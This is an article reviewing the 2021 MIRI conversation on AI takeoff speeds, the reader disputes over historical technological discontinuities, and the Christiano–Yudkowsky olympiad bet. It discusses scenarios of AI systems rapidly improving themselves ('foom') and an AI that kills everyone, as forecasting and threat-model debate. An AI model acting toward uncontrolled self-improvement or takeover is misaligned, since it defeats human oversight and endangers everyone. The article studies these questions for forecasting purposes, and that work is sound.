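# The 2021 MIRI conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism: disputes in the comments and later assessments

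## What the 2021 conversation claimed about past technologies

The *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* is the transcript of a 2021 online discussion about whether advanced artificial intelligence will arrive through steady, foreseeable improvement or in a sudden jump. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it late that year as part of a series of debates. The participants agreed that AI could transform the world, but disagreed about how much people can learn about AI from ships, aeroplanes and atomic bombs.

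The nine participants mostly knew one another's views already. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expected a jump in AI progress, and his MIRI colleagues Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares largely argued his side. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI and by then head of the Alignment Research Center, expected gradual change. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, the researcher Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy leaned toward Christiano's view to differing degrees. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also took part. MIRI dates the conversation to 23 September to 2 October 2021. The transcript appeared on 9 December on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where people in this field post their work.

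### The terms of the dispute

Tallinn called the two camps "catastrophists" and "gradualists". Catastrophists such as Yudkowsky think that evolution was slowly improving early human brains when it happened to produce the core of general reasoning, and that our ancestors then went from "banana classifiers to spaceship builders". They expect AI to make a similar jump, only faster. Gradualists such as Christiano reply that brains merely reached the level at which culture could accumulate, and that this accumulated culture led to spaceships. They expect change to speed up as machines take over human work, without a sudden jump in the machines' abilities. Both camps are discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Bensinger meant AI that can take up biochemistry or particle physics, as humans did without having evolved specifically for either.

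"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it would be slow, which he defined in a way that economic statistics could test. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or just under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be slow; the same essay puts his chance of a fast takeoff at about one third. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the definition on 14 September, Yudkowsky was happy to argue that growth would instead stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone.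 He had in mind "foom", very rapid self-improvement by an AI system.

A "discontinuity" is a jump in some measure of a technology far above what its earlier trend predicted. The research group AI Impacts counts the size of such jumps in years. If a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) would call this a 95-year discontinuity. The result depends heavily on the measure chosen. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. In a zero-to-one change, an ability appears that did not exist before. Such jumps would be infinitely large by this method, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats them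 separately. Much of the 2021 argument was about whether AGI is a zero-to-one change.

### Work, money and thresholds

Christiano based his case on the beliefs that making anything valuable generally takes a lot of work and that bigger returns generally attract more people. He called the first a strong empirical fact about technology and the second a slightly weaker fact about sociology. He said that the two "combine disjunctively", apparently meaning that either would be enough to make a surprise unlikely. Small ideas rarely have huge effects, and many people are already searching wherever huge effects seem possible.

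The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 looks like an exception, since two bicycle makers built it. Christiano had addressed it two days earlier, while arguing over the same history with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. He said that so few people were working on flight because the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered to anyone. He granted that the atomic bomb was the hardest case for him. But even the bomb took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and the country that built it was outspending everyone else on weapons.

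Yudkowsky agreed that things often take much work, but objected that gradualism doesn't follow without further premises: that AGI will cost something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion will already buy large benefits because there are no big thresholds on the way. In his experience, 20 or 200 people sometimes do the job, and there isn't always a predecessor that could do much of the same. He had given examples on 14 September. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, an almost critical pile in the same squash court produced next to no power. The Wrights built prototypes too, but not ones that flew 80% slower. So a slightly worse version can come first without having nearly the same effect. This is a good objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that thresholds of this kind are common, and Christiano's claim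 was about what usually happens.

### Steve Jobs and his successor

On 28 September Yudkowsky tested gradualist reasoning on people instead of machines. Steve Jobs, he said, could not find anyone with even 90% of his taste in interface design to take over Apple, though he could offer almost unlimited money. Another successful founder had told Yudkowsky that $100 million would be a fair price for someone who could do 80% of the founder's job. Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake himself. He had spent years writing the essays known as the Sequences because he believed there must be many young people close to him in ability who would develop if given the right hints, and by his account the gamble had largely failed.

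He inferred a "Sparse World Hypothesis" from this, which holds that remarkable people have few near equals because becoming one requires passing many thresholds at once. He argued that if even the top humans have no close runners-up among billions of people built to nearly the same design, there is little reason to expect the leading AGI project to have them among far fewer projects. He added that anyone who reasoned as gradualists do, without knowing the outcome, would have predicted an easy succession at Apple.

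Christiano did not recognise the prediction as his own. He expects progress in a field to resemble that field's past progress, which implies nothing about how widely talent varies between people. He pointed out that progress in batteries, solar panels and microscopes is unsurprising nearly every year, and that Yudkowsky must have some way of expecting that too, or he would be constantly surprised.

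Ngo asked whether there was any source for Jobs having searched hard for someone other than Tim Cook, and noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Yudkowsky was relying on his memory of something Nick Beckstead, an acquaintance, had told him in person, so the claim had little factual support. His better argument did not depend on Apple. He argued that if gradualism applies to some domains and not to others, somebody should be able to state the rule in advance. Otherwise it is like claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, and then deciding which occasions were Heady by checking how the coin landed.

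Shulman came closest to stating a rule, which was to use broad data and do the math. Measured abilities follow roughly normal or log-normal distributions, and Jobs was an extreme outlier. Few people have several rare traits at once. (If three traits are unrelated and each occurs in one person in a thousand, about eight people alive have all three.) Markets then magnify the differences, since better managers end up running bigger companies, where each decision is worth more. Shulman also read data on technological leads as showing that the front-runner is typically months to a few years ahead. On this account, people like Jobs can be rare and the AI race crowded, because each claim rests on separate evidence. Yudkowsky had correctly predicted that Shulman or Christiano would offer an explanation like this after the fact, but anyone can look up lead times without knowing who succeeded Jobs.

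### The alien in 1800

The longest exchange among Christiano and colleagues was about whether the history of technology bears on AGI at all. Bensinger had raised the question in the preceding conversation. He argued that whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that does science at human level without enormous computing power is a fact about computation, and he could not see what the sizes of ships and bridges had to do with it. In a chat with Christiano and Yudkowsky held between 22 and 24 September, Cotra answered on Christiano's behalf that new things start as poor prototypes and make a large impact only after much investment. Bensinger accepted that the first AGI will be worse than later ones. But he said the argument also requires the first AGI to be unimpressive compared with the AI systems that came before it, and he knew of no physical mechanism that would guarantee this.

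He then imagined an alien telling somebody in 1800 that new physics will one day let humans build bombs able to destroy cities. Bensinger thought a lone mad scientist was only moderately less likely than a nation to build the first one in this story, because nearly all of the story's strangeness lies in such bombs existing at all. Because of the physics involved, a nuclear weapon in fact needs rare materials and a huge engineering effort, which nobody in 1800 could have worked out from the history of gunpowder.

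Bensinger next asked whether a bomb that can destroy at least a city might also ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. He argued that someone who gives sudden superhuman AI a tiny probability because nothing so consequential has happened before should give this a tiny probability too, which he thought would be plainly wrong. The bomb works by a different mechanism from gunpowder, so its power depends on physics that the person in 1800 has not studied, and the record of boats and buildings is negligible evidence. He conceded that the real bomb did not destroy the Earth and that there may have been some valid way to suspect in 1800 that it wouldn't, but he said this would have been only a suspicion, not a confident claim.

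Shah began from the same ignorance. He reasoned that if one in 20 past technologies had made a discontinuous jump in something people care about, the starting probability for the next technology would be about 5%, to be adjusted as details came in. He agreed that "totally new physics" should shift the estimate for the bomb. For AI he also started from about 5%, but found no detail that should move him far. As far as he could see, the human brain was not a different kind of thing from the neural networks already in use, and he saw no more reason to single out human-level intelligence than the first bridge longer than ten metres. He assumed the 5% for the sake of argument, and the conversation included no count of cases to support it. Readers soon disputed the figure and several of the historical examples.

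Bensinger objected that he was appealing to humans, a known case of general intelligence taking over the world, and not to mysterious new physics. He thought a closer parallel would be an alien who says that the bomb uses processes like those in the Sun. He argued that once it is clear that somebody is building a new human, so to speak, it no longer matters how often past inventions had such effects.

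Shah replied that a person in 1800 might reasonably have thought the Sun was a very large fire, in which case the hint would add little. It seems informative partly because of what we know now. He thought that talk of "processes like those in the human brain" misleads people in the same way. He also defended using base rates under ignorance with an example. Someone who knows nothing about a random American called Alice can put the chance that she keeps a fake skeleton hidden at home below 10%, then raise it sharply on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

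Ngo suggested that history might help even if bombs and brains have nothing in common, because it shows how rare great leaps of insight are and may show that people habitually overrate new technology. Bensinger was not persuaded, at least about the bomb, because someone could know that building it takes few insights and still not know its yield. By the end Shah agreed with him about the bomb, but they still disagreed about whether AGI involves anything comparable to totally new physics. Shah guessed that it does not, and was more confident of this the sooner AGI arrives, presumably because there would be less time for a new kind of AI to appear.

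### Has the Wright Flyer of AI already flown?

The two sides also interpreted the Wright brothers' success differently. For Yudkowsky, nothing flew until the Wright Flyer did, and AGI may arrive just as suddenly. Soares observed that gradualists think AI's equivalent of the Flyer has already appeared. They identify it as AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and compare the years since to the slow progress from Kitty Hawk to commercial airlines. This comparison assumes that the basic insights needed for AGI have already been found. If major ones are still missing, as Yudkowsky believed, AlexNet is more like the machines that failed to fly before the Flyer. The history of aviation can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept that history and disagree about which stage of it AI has reached.

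Karnofsky worried that if he accepted Bensinger's reasoning and gave more than 5% to a jump in AI because it "depends on facts about some physical domain", he could not see how to refuse the same odds to "a kajillion other claims" from startups that said they were about to revolutionise their industries. Peter Thiel, an investor known for seeking valuable secrets that others have missed, had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky thought none had come close to its vision. This seems a fair challenge to the claim that ignorance of the physics justifies high odds. It is weaker against the bookshop argument, because no battery startup can point to an earlier battery that took over the world. Karnofsky partly acknowledged this difference, writing that all he could say in imitation of the other side was that general intelligence is "different".

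### GPT-3 and a very slow foom

Christiano thought a more central question in the dispute was whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would foom if engineers put five person-years of work into it. Yudkowsky was unsure which answer Christiano would give, but guessed no.

On 21 September Christiano agreed that GPT-3 does not foom and just keeps producing web pages. But in the same conversation he proposed asking how long any given AI would take to foom, and guessed that the answer halves every year or so. Over 30 years, that would shorten the time by a factor of about a billion. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would foom even if given a billion times as long as the systems of 30 years later would need. Cotra suggested that both men expected the time to start at infinity, for systems that could never foom, but that Yudkowsky expected it to fall straight to something fairly short, while Christiano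 expected it to fall to something very long and then keep shrinking.

Christiano replied on 29 September that GPT-3 would foom with very little engineering effort, only much more slowly than humans had. His best guess was that humans were smart enough to do it over a few hundred thousand years. He acknowledged that in practice GPT-3's computers would break before it learned to repair them, so by some definitions it would not foom at all. But he thought the important threshold was outpacing human civilisation, and he expected AI to be able to maintain its own machines well before then.

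## The dispute over the historical cases

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Shah had assumed, for the sake of argument, that one in 20 past technologies made a big jump. A LessWrong commenter objected that the true rate was much higher and posted a table of 50 technologies, 12 of which (24%) he had marked as having a plausible big discontinuity. The commenter was evidently the forecaster Nuño Sempere, because the wording matches a table that Sempere had put online more than a year earlier (*Added techprior database*, 2020).

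In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere took the 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He expected the list to be close to a random sample because its editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. He read up on each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and used his own judgement to decide that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. The 12 big discontinuities were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors (which he rated only a "maybe") and PCR, the standard method of copying DNA.

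He warned that someone interested in discontinuities is likely to find too many. His entry for aviation suggests he was right to worry. He explains the jump by saying that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than their predecessors, but gives no measure of progress.

AI Impacts measured jumps carefully, but in 38 trends that it picked because they looked likely to contain them. It called a jump "large" if the jump equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. About 32% of the trends had at least one jump that was both, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

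Sempere combined the two sources and reasoned that if a third of his 12 big cases held up under proper measurement, four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, would remain. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere had rated seven of these as big, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust. Applying a rate of three in seven to Sempere's 12 big cases would make the overall rate about 10%, though seven cases are too few to distinguish this from 8%.

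The same researcher suspected that some of Sempere's categories were too broad. Robotics, for example, covers many technologies, so it has more chances to show a discontinuity than a narrow category like condoms. To check, Sempere sorted his list into broad and narrow fields and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group, so breadth doesn't seem to have inflated that figure.

### Shah's reasons for going lower

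Shah thought 24% was "pretty reasonable" as the chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history. But the 2021 argument was about a jump at one particular point, when AI first reaches roughly human level. For example, if a technology's history is divided into five equal stretches and a jump is equally likely in each, a 24% chance over the whole history works out to about 5% per stretch. With ten stretches, it would be about 2.5%.

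So the survey and Shah's 5% can both be right. The weak point is the assumption that jumps are evenly spread, since catastrophists think a jump is much more likely near human level than elsewhere. Past jumps were not evenly spread either. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, such a change coincided with a discontinuity.

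Shah also pointed out that people have worked on AI for 60 years and now put great effort into it, so they have probably found most of the easy improvements. Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions that AI Impacts had not yet answered, but its data offer some support for the idea that effort makes discontinuities rarer. Sixteen trends measured features of products, such as the size of ships, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six measured how well a product did its main job, where people presumably try hardest, and averaged 0.3 discontinuities, none of them large. AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years in its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, although the image-recognition trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

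Another reader questioned whether AI is a single mature field. Reinforcement learning, which trains systems to act in the world through trial and error, was much less developed in 2021 than other areas of machine learning, and the reader thought it was more likely to be the bottleneck for AGI. If so, a small group could still make a big advance in the area limiting progress toward AGI.

Shah's third reason was that nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump in AI. He thought that people could have predicted jumps like nuclear weapons and spaceflight from the physics, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2026) gives him some support in *Strange even to the men who used them*, since the idea of atomic bombs came from the novelist H. G. Wells a quarter of a century before anyone discovered nuclear fission. But imagining a weapon is much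 easier than forecasting one. Grace writes that scientists seem not to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already well worth building them on a huge scale. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who was chief of staff of the US armed forces and had taught physics, said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. His mistake supports Bensinger's argument more than Shah's, because experience with ordinary explosives misled him about a weapon that worked differently.

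Finally, Shah thought the jump under discussion was far bigger than Sempere's big ones. He likened it to a first city-destroying bomb that also destroys the Earth. He conceded that AI will matter more than most technologies, so a jump of ordinary size in some AI measure could have unusually large effects. He also thought milder surprises, such as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, were more likely. Together, his reasons would have put him well below 5% if he had ignored the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong. He considered the third reason his main disagreement with Yudkowsky.

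Sempere raised his own estimate of the chance of a large, robust discontinuity in AI from about 10% to about 30%, partly because GPT-3 might have been one. He said that he had not done this in a principled way.

### The cases one by one

Shah went through the 12 big cases, warning that he knew very little about most of them. He discounted several because few people had been trying to improve the thing that jumped. Petroleum use took off around 1850, but the use of anything shoots up when it replaces something worse. Shah wanted to know whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances had jumped too. Ford produced cars much faster than earlier manufacturers, but cars had only just become worth selling, so there had been little time to speed up production.

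Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War because governments spent heavily on it, and gradualists expect more effort to bring more progress. But spending can also jump. In a comment on Sempere's post, a reader estimated how far ahead a secret United States AI project would be if it had run for five years at a cost of about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Based on how fast AI's use of computing power was then growing, the reader's estimate was slightly under four years, which is too small a jump for AI Impacts to count.

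Aviation is harder to dismiss than Shah suggested. He called the first flight a zero-to-one change with little practical effect, and said he expected AI to gain particular skills, such as arithmetic, just as abruptly. Airspeed records support his view, since AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1903 and 1976, and that jump was 19 years. But the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, put the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend.

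Grace explains how gradual progress in range and speed can produce a sudden change in what people can do, although someone who tracks both may see it coming. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909, so a Flyer able to cross the Atlantic in 1903 would have been only six years ahead of ocean liners. But planes could not cross until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles brought another jump in 1957, equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate, which Grace thinks an observer of rocket speeds could have predicted.

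Shah was more willing to count rockets. Sempere's table lists one type of nozzle as raising efficiency from 2% to 64%, and Shah said this sounded relevant to AI but he would want numbers. AI Impacts found a 120-year jump in altitude with the German V-2 rocket, but Grace leaves it off the list of ten events that were both large and robust.

Shah thought aluminium was probably a match too. Patricia Plunkert of the US Geological Survey reports that it cost more than silver in the early 1880s and that merchants sold it by the troy ounce. In 1886 inventors applied for patents on the electrolytic process that made large-scale production possible. These facts suggest that the price fell dramatically, but only a series of yearly prices would show how suddenly.

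Shah also counted printing as a jump, and thought it was possible partly because so few people had been trying to improve book production. Each year scribes spent about 25,000 person-years on some 50,000 manuscripts, and presumably far less work went into finding better methods. AI Impacts was less sure, because English book prices fell sharply after the printing press but had fallen about as much not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. The change in growth was clearer, with the doubling time of book production falling from 104 years to 43.

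Sempere wrongly suggested that the Chinese invented printing for a difficult script, and that it became far more efficient once Europeans applied it to the Latin alphabet. Another reader replied that Chinese and European printers had almost certainly had no contact. Gutenberg's most important innovation, a way to mass-produce metal type from a mould with special lead alloys, had no Chinese precedent. Europe also had cheap paper from water-powered mills. Sempere accepted the correction. It doesn't affect whether printing improved suddenly, but it removes an example of an existing technology that another could exploit.

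Whether radio counts as a break from gradual progress depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Shah saw very fast progress driven by frequent inventions, which he thought was compatible with gradualism. But he sympathised with the complaint that AI Impacts had chosen a curve that made the history look smooth, and said he would not have picked it in advance. Similarly, the giant steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if engineers in the 1850s expected steady linear or exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years early if they expected the accelerating curve that warships had been following.

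Sempere's candidate among transistors was the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. Shah noted that it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that its advantages took decades of further work. Another reader argued that people mostly care about how much computing a dollar buys, and cited 2007 data from the economist William Nordhaus showing that the rate of improvement was practically unchanged around 1959, when engineers invented the MOSFET. This seems to settle the question for cost, and Sempere had doubts about the case anyway.

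Shah accepted that nuclear weapons were a jump and that the jump mattered, but stressed the huge effort behind them. More energy for the same weight did not immediately bring overwhelming power over other countries. Readers of *Uncontrollable super powerful explosives*, a short story that compares nuclear weapons with AI, disagreed about how much power it brought. One argued that the few bombs of the late 1940s could not have won a war against the Soviet Union without a long struggle, and that overwhelming power required hundreds of missiles with hydrogen bombs. Another thought that dozens of early bombs might have been enough.

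Shah's verdicts leave nuclear weapons, printing, rockets, aluminium and possibly spaceflight as discontinuities. That is 8% to 10% of the 50 technologies, about what Sempere got when he allowed for stricter measurement. Shah and Sempere were much closer on the historical record than the figures of 24% and 5% suggest.

### Why the first bombs worked so well

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that may explain their jump. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, the project to build them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, scientists recognised the possibility late, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A reader of the 2021 transcript suggested another explanation, that the theory came before the machine.

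Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the theory of how efficient such an engine can be until 1824. For those 126 years, engineers improved steam engines largely by trial and error. The early ones burned so much coal that they were worth running only beside a coal mine. The designers of the atomic bomb could calculate the maximum possible yield from the masses of atoms and the energy of their decay products, and they knew how much they would gain by purifying the material. According to the reader, this is why the first bombs came close to the physical optimum, given the industry available, while the first steam engines were far from theirs.

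"Close" is too strong, since the Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium. But the designers knew from theory, before they had a weak version to learn from, that the bomb would be worth building. If this explanation is right, it favours the gradualists on AI, because engineers have developed neural networks mostly by experiment and still have no theory that predicts what a new one can do. It would favour Yudkowsky if somebody found such a theory first.

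The same reader disagreed with Christiano about the Wright brothers. The brothers saw that the hardest part would be learning to fly, because a pilot whose first flight is in a powered aeroplane will probably crash on landing. So they tethered a plane without an engine and flew it like a kite until they had practised enough. The reader argued that nobody discovers this method by trying many things at random, because a failed attempt can kill the pilot.

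Christiano had said that the Flyer was worth little until others improved it. The reader thought the Wrights had a valuable lead and wasted it. After winning a patent on flight control in 1906, they seemed to put more effort into suing competitors than into building a better aeroplane. The reader suggested this tentatively, after a glance at Wikipedia. If it is right, the Wrights' small profits are weak evidence of how valuable an early breakthrough can be.

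### What anyone could have known in 1800

One reader challenged Bensinger's claim that people in 1800 could not have been confident that a city-destroying bomb would leave the Earth intact. The reader argued that meteors strike and volcanoes erupt without setting off a chain reaction that consumes the planet, and that the ground contains many concentrations of different materials, none of which has blown up the world. The reader compared this with the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, is safe because cosmic rays with higher energies hit the Earth all the time and do no harm. If the radiation from one bomb could sterilise the planet, natural nuclear reactors would have done it already. The reader also thought it predictable that only a large organisation could build the bomb. Cheap combinations of ordinary materials have occurred many times without destroying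 a city, so a weapon that can do it probably needs something rare and expensive.

Another reader replied, correctly, that nobody in 1800 knew of cosmic rays or natural reactors. Cosmic rays were discovered in 1912, and the first known natural reactor, at Oklo in Gabon, in 1972. The reply added that everything people had observed by 1800 was consistent with a world in which any nuclear explosion ignites its surroundings. If the alien had truthfully said that the bomb used an extremely fast chain reaction, people might reasonably have become more worried. Also, anyone looking back from a world that survived will tend to think survival was likely.

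The first reader then admitted that an average scientist of 1800 would have known nothing useful about nuclear weapons. There was evidence, such as the colours of heated metals, but only a superhuman mind could have worked out the physics from it. Scientists of the time could also observe volcanoes and meteors, but these show only that those particular events don't set off a runaway reaction, so Bensinger's conclusion still holds.

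The first reader still thought the example offered hope for AI, because people now reason better about unfamiliar phenomena than they did in 1800 and may be able to do the same with intelligence. The second reader answered that nobody knows whether the path to AGI is smooth or jumpy. Other primates' brains are a fraction of the size of human brains, and their ability to handle complex ideas seems to be a much smaller fraction of human ability, but nobody knows why, or whether it matters for AI.

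### The Sun as a precedent

Another reader imagined a gradualist and a catastrophist debating the future of explosives in 1870. The gradualist expects incremental progress because black powder and dynamite already exist and many people are improving them. The catastrophist replies that the Sun must have an unknown source of energy, because the physicist Lord Kelvin had calculated that a ball of gas heated by its own gravitational collapse would shine for only some millions of years, and the Earth is far older. It would be a strange coincidence, the catastrophist argues, if that source were only about as powerful as the best dynamite once people learned to release it.

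This comparison treats humans like the Sun, as an existing example of something far beyond current machines. The reader saw an important difference in that physicists could show that neither chemical fuel nor gravity was enough to power the Sun, while nobody has a comparable proof that human intelligence is more than a larger version of what AI already does. Even the argument about the Sun was less secure in 1870 than it looks now, because it relied on the geologists' age for the Earth. Kelvin trusted his own calculation and concluded that the geologists were wrong.

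*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* tells a similar story. One reader objected that nuclear weapons are a cherry-picked example, since somebody in the nineteenth century could have argued in much the same way for personal jetpacks or routine trips to Mars. The story's author replied that readers should forget that nuclear weapons exist and judge the arguments by what the two characters knew. This is a fair way to read the story, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the author chose the example knowing that nuclear weapons were later built.

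Another reader pointed out that the Sun produces very little power for its size. Its great age and brightness show that it holds an enormous store of energy, but not that anyone could release such energy all at once. Similarly, humans show that general intelligence can transform the world, but not that it can do so quickly, since they took tens of thousands of years. Gradualists attribute the transformation to accumulated culture, a familiar process that might be enough to explain human success, much as gravitational collapse once seemed enough to explain sunlight. Nobody has yet found a calculation showing that culture is not enough.

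## Attempts to turn the disagreement into predictions and bets

Commenters also argued about Christiano's claim that GPT-3 would foom after five person-years of engineering. One, who had not challenged the claim during the conversation, called it "really wild". The commenter agreed that language models not very different from GPT-3 might sometimes have new ideas about machine learning, but thought this was far from accelerating self-improvement. To the commenter, a few years of engineering didn't seem enough to get GPT-3 to make useful changes to itself reliably, unless the changes came mostly from a search through possible programs that used an astronomical amount of computing.

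Christiano did have an astronomical amount of computation in mind. Engineers would do their five years of work first and then leave GPT-3 alone for billions of years with a computer that performs about 10²⁵ operations per second. (Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so this computer could repeat the training about 30 times every second.) The hardware would have to be perfectly reliable, or somebody else would have to maintain it. Perhaps a billion copies of GPT-3 would start new training runs, search through huge numbers of options, learn by computation-heavy trial and error, and copy whichever of them had done well at other tasks.

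He expected the first meaningful improvement to take up most of the time, and each later one to probably come faster than the one before. A model twice as large might need only a quarter or half as much total computing.

This is why Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's idea of a critical threshold, below which self-improvement fizzles out and above which it runs away. Suppose that a slightly smarter model would foom in 20 years. If today's model can make itself slightly smarter, Christiano argued, then it will probably foom in about 20 years too. Weaker models would take longer, but the time would not jump from 20 years to never at any point. The argument works only if each model can take the next step in a reasonable time, and the commenter doubted that GPT-3 could. Christiano acknowledged that the curve might be "crazy unfavorable" by the time one goes down to GPT-3.

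Another reader pointed out that anyone with unlimited computing power could rerun evolution, so the disagreement had to be about limited computing power. The reader suggested asking whether something like GPT-3.5 would reach superintelligence after a few more decades of hardware progress. That question is easier to test than a claim about billions of years, but nobody could settle it soon.

### Forecasts that nobody could score

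A reader noticed that Christiano had made a more testable claim in a comment on the transcript of the September chat with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He thought it "pretty likely" that within five years, bigger models and known techniques would be enough to build a system clearly "on track" to foom. The system would propose changes to itself and evaluate them well enough to keep moving in the right direction, though very slowly and with the judgement of a dumb child. He put the chance that such a system would actually exist at perhaps 10%, and much higher if somebody made a serious effort.

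The reader tried to turn this into a bet. Yudkowsky would presumably expect a system to foom soon after it was on track to, while Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years first. The reader would therefore be surprised if by 2027 anyone could point to an AI that had been on track to foom for a full year without fooming. Christiano replied only that being on track comes "a very long way before" fooming. The reader named no odds or stakes, and nobody in the thread accepted the bet. It would also have been hard to judge, because Christiano defined a system as on track when both he and Yudkowsky say it is.

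The comment about the immaturity of reinforcement learning was also a forecast. The commenter concluded that lumpy progress toward AGI fits Yudkowsky's view "a tiny bit better", at least if AGI arrives before another 10 or 20 years of refinement make progress smoother. The forecast had no date or measure, so no result could show it was wrong.

Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano. This frustrated Christiano, who offered to forecast any benchmark or industry Yudkowsky cared to name. Yudkowsky answered that the future is mostly unpredictable, and that he would not be surprised if the final approach to catastrophe began in 2022. His one guess was that a network the size of GPT-3 was already large enough to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if somebody found the right way to train it, but he would not say when that would happen. Christiano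 didn't think such a translator would be surprising, so they had nothing to bet on.

One reader concluded that Yudkowsky was less certain than Christiano about the near future and expected roughly gradual progress until foom. In that case, no run of successful gradualist forecasts could change his mind before it was too late. Christiano disagreed. He thought Yudkowsky did not know how to use gradualist rules of thumb, and that making predictions in advance would show him how well those rules work.

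Readers also looked for tests outside AI. One restated gradualism as the claim that the more effort people put into improving some measure, the more smoothly it will grow. Another offered to bet against this on the lifespan of mice, again without setting a date. The second reader argued that the major diseases of ageing may share a single cause, and that fixing it would cure them all at once, much as finding the core of intelligence would bring a jump in AI.

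The same comments show why it matters to write forecasts down. Yudkowsky remembered that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given DeepMind's program AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A reader checked two forecasting sites and found probabilities of 65% and 64% from just before the match. AlphaGo had surprised people earlier, though. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that at the current rate of improvement, programs might beat the world champion in about a decade.

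### A wager on school mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one clear public wager, during a later exchange in the same series in November 2021. They bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal there by the end of 2025. He set aside the open-source requirement of an existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, because it could disqualify a system that was good enough.

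Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, looked up old problems and medal thresholds before settling on his numbers. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that contest would win gold, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and after emailing Yudkowsky he treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

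Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. The bet is scored by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual result. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold, and Christiano gave 8%, so a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of two, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold, the probabilities would be 92% for Christiano and 84% for Yudkowsky, which favors Christiano by a factor of about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit. Somebody who had trusted them equally could then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one.

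A single bet of this kind provides little evidence. If one of the two probabilities was exactly right, it would take 20 to 25 similar bets, on average, to produce one bit of evidence favoring it over the other. Christiano called such updates "slow going" and wished for a bigger portfolio of bets.

He also said how a gold medal would change his views. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends on engineering effort and how society directs it, rather than on slow, smooth scaling. It would also be some evidence that his error bars were too narrow and that Yudkowsky was right that the future is hard to predict.

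The step from 30% to 50% implies that he thought a gold medal more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff (about 13%) as in any other (about 6%). By the same arithmetic, four contests without a gold medal should have lowered his estimate from 30% to only about 28%.

### How much could a gold medal measure?

Christiano doubted that the bet tested the main disagreement, because it tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. It was a weak test of extending trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, and of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. Other questions would have been more relevant, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one on which they disagreed. They had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk a bold prediction, but found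 no clear-cut one that would resolve "before the end of days".

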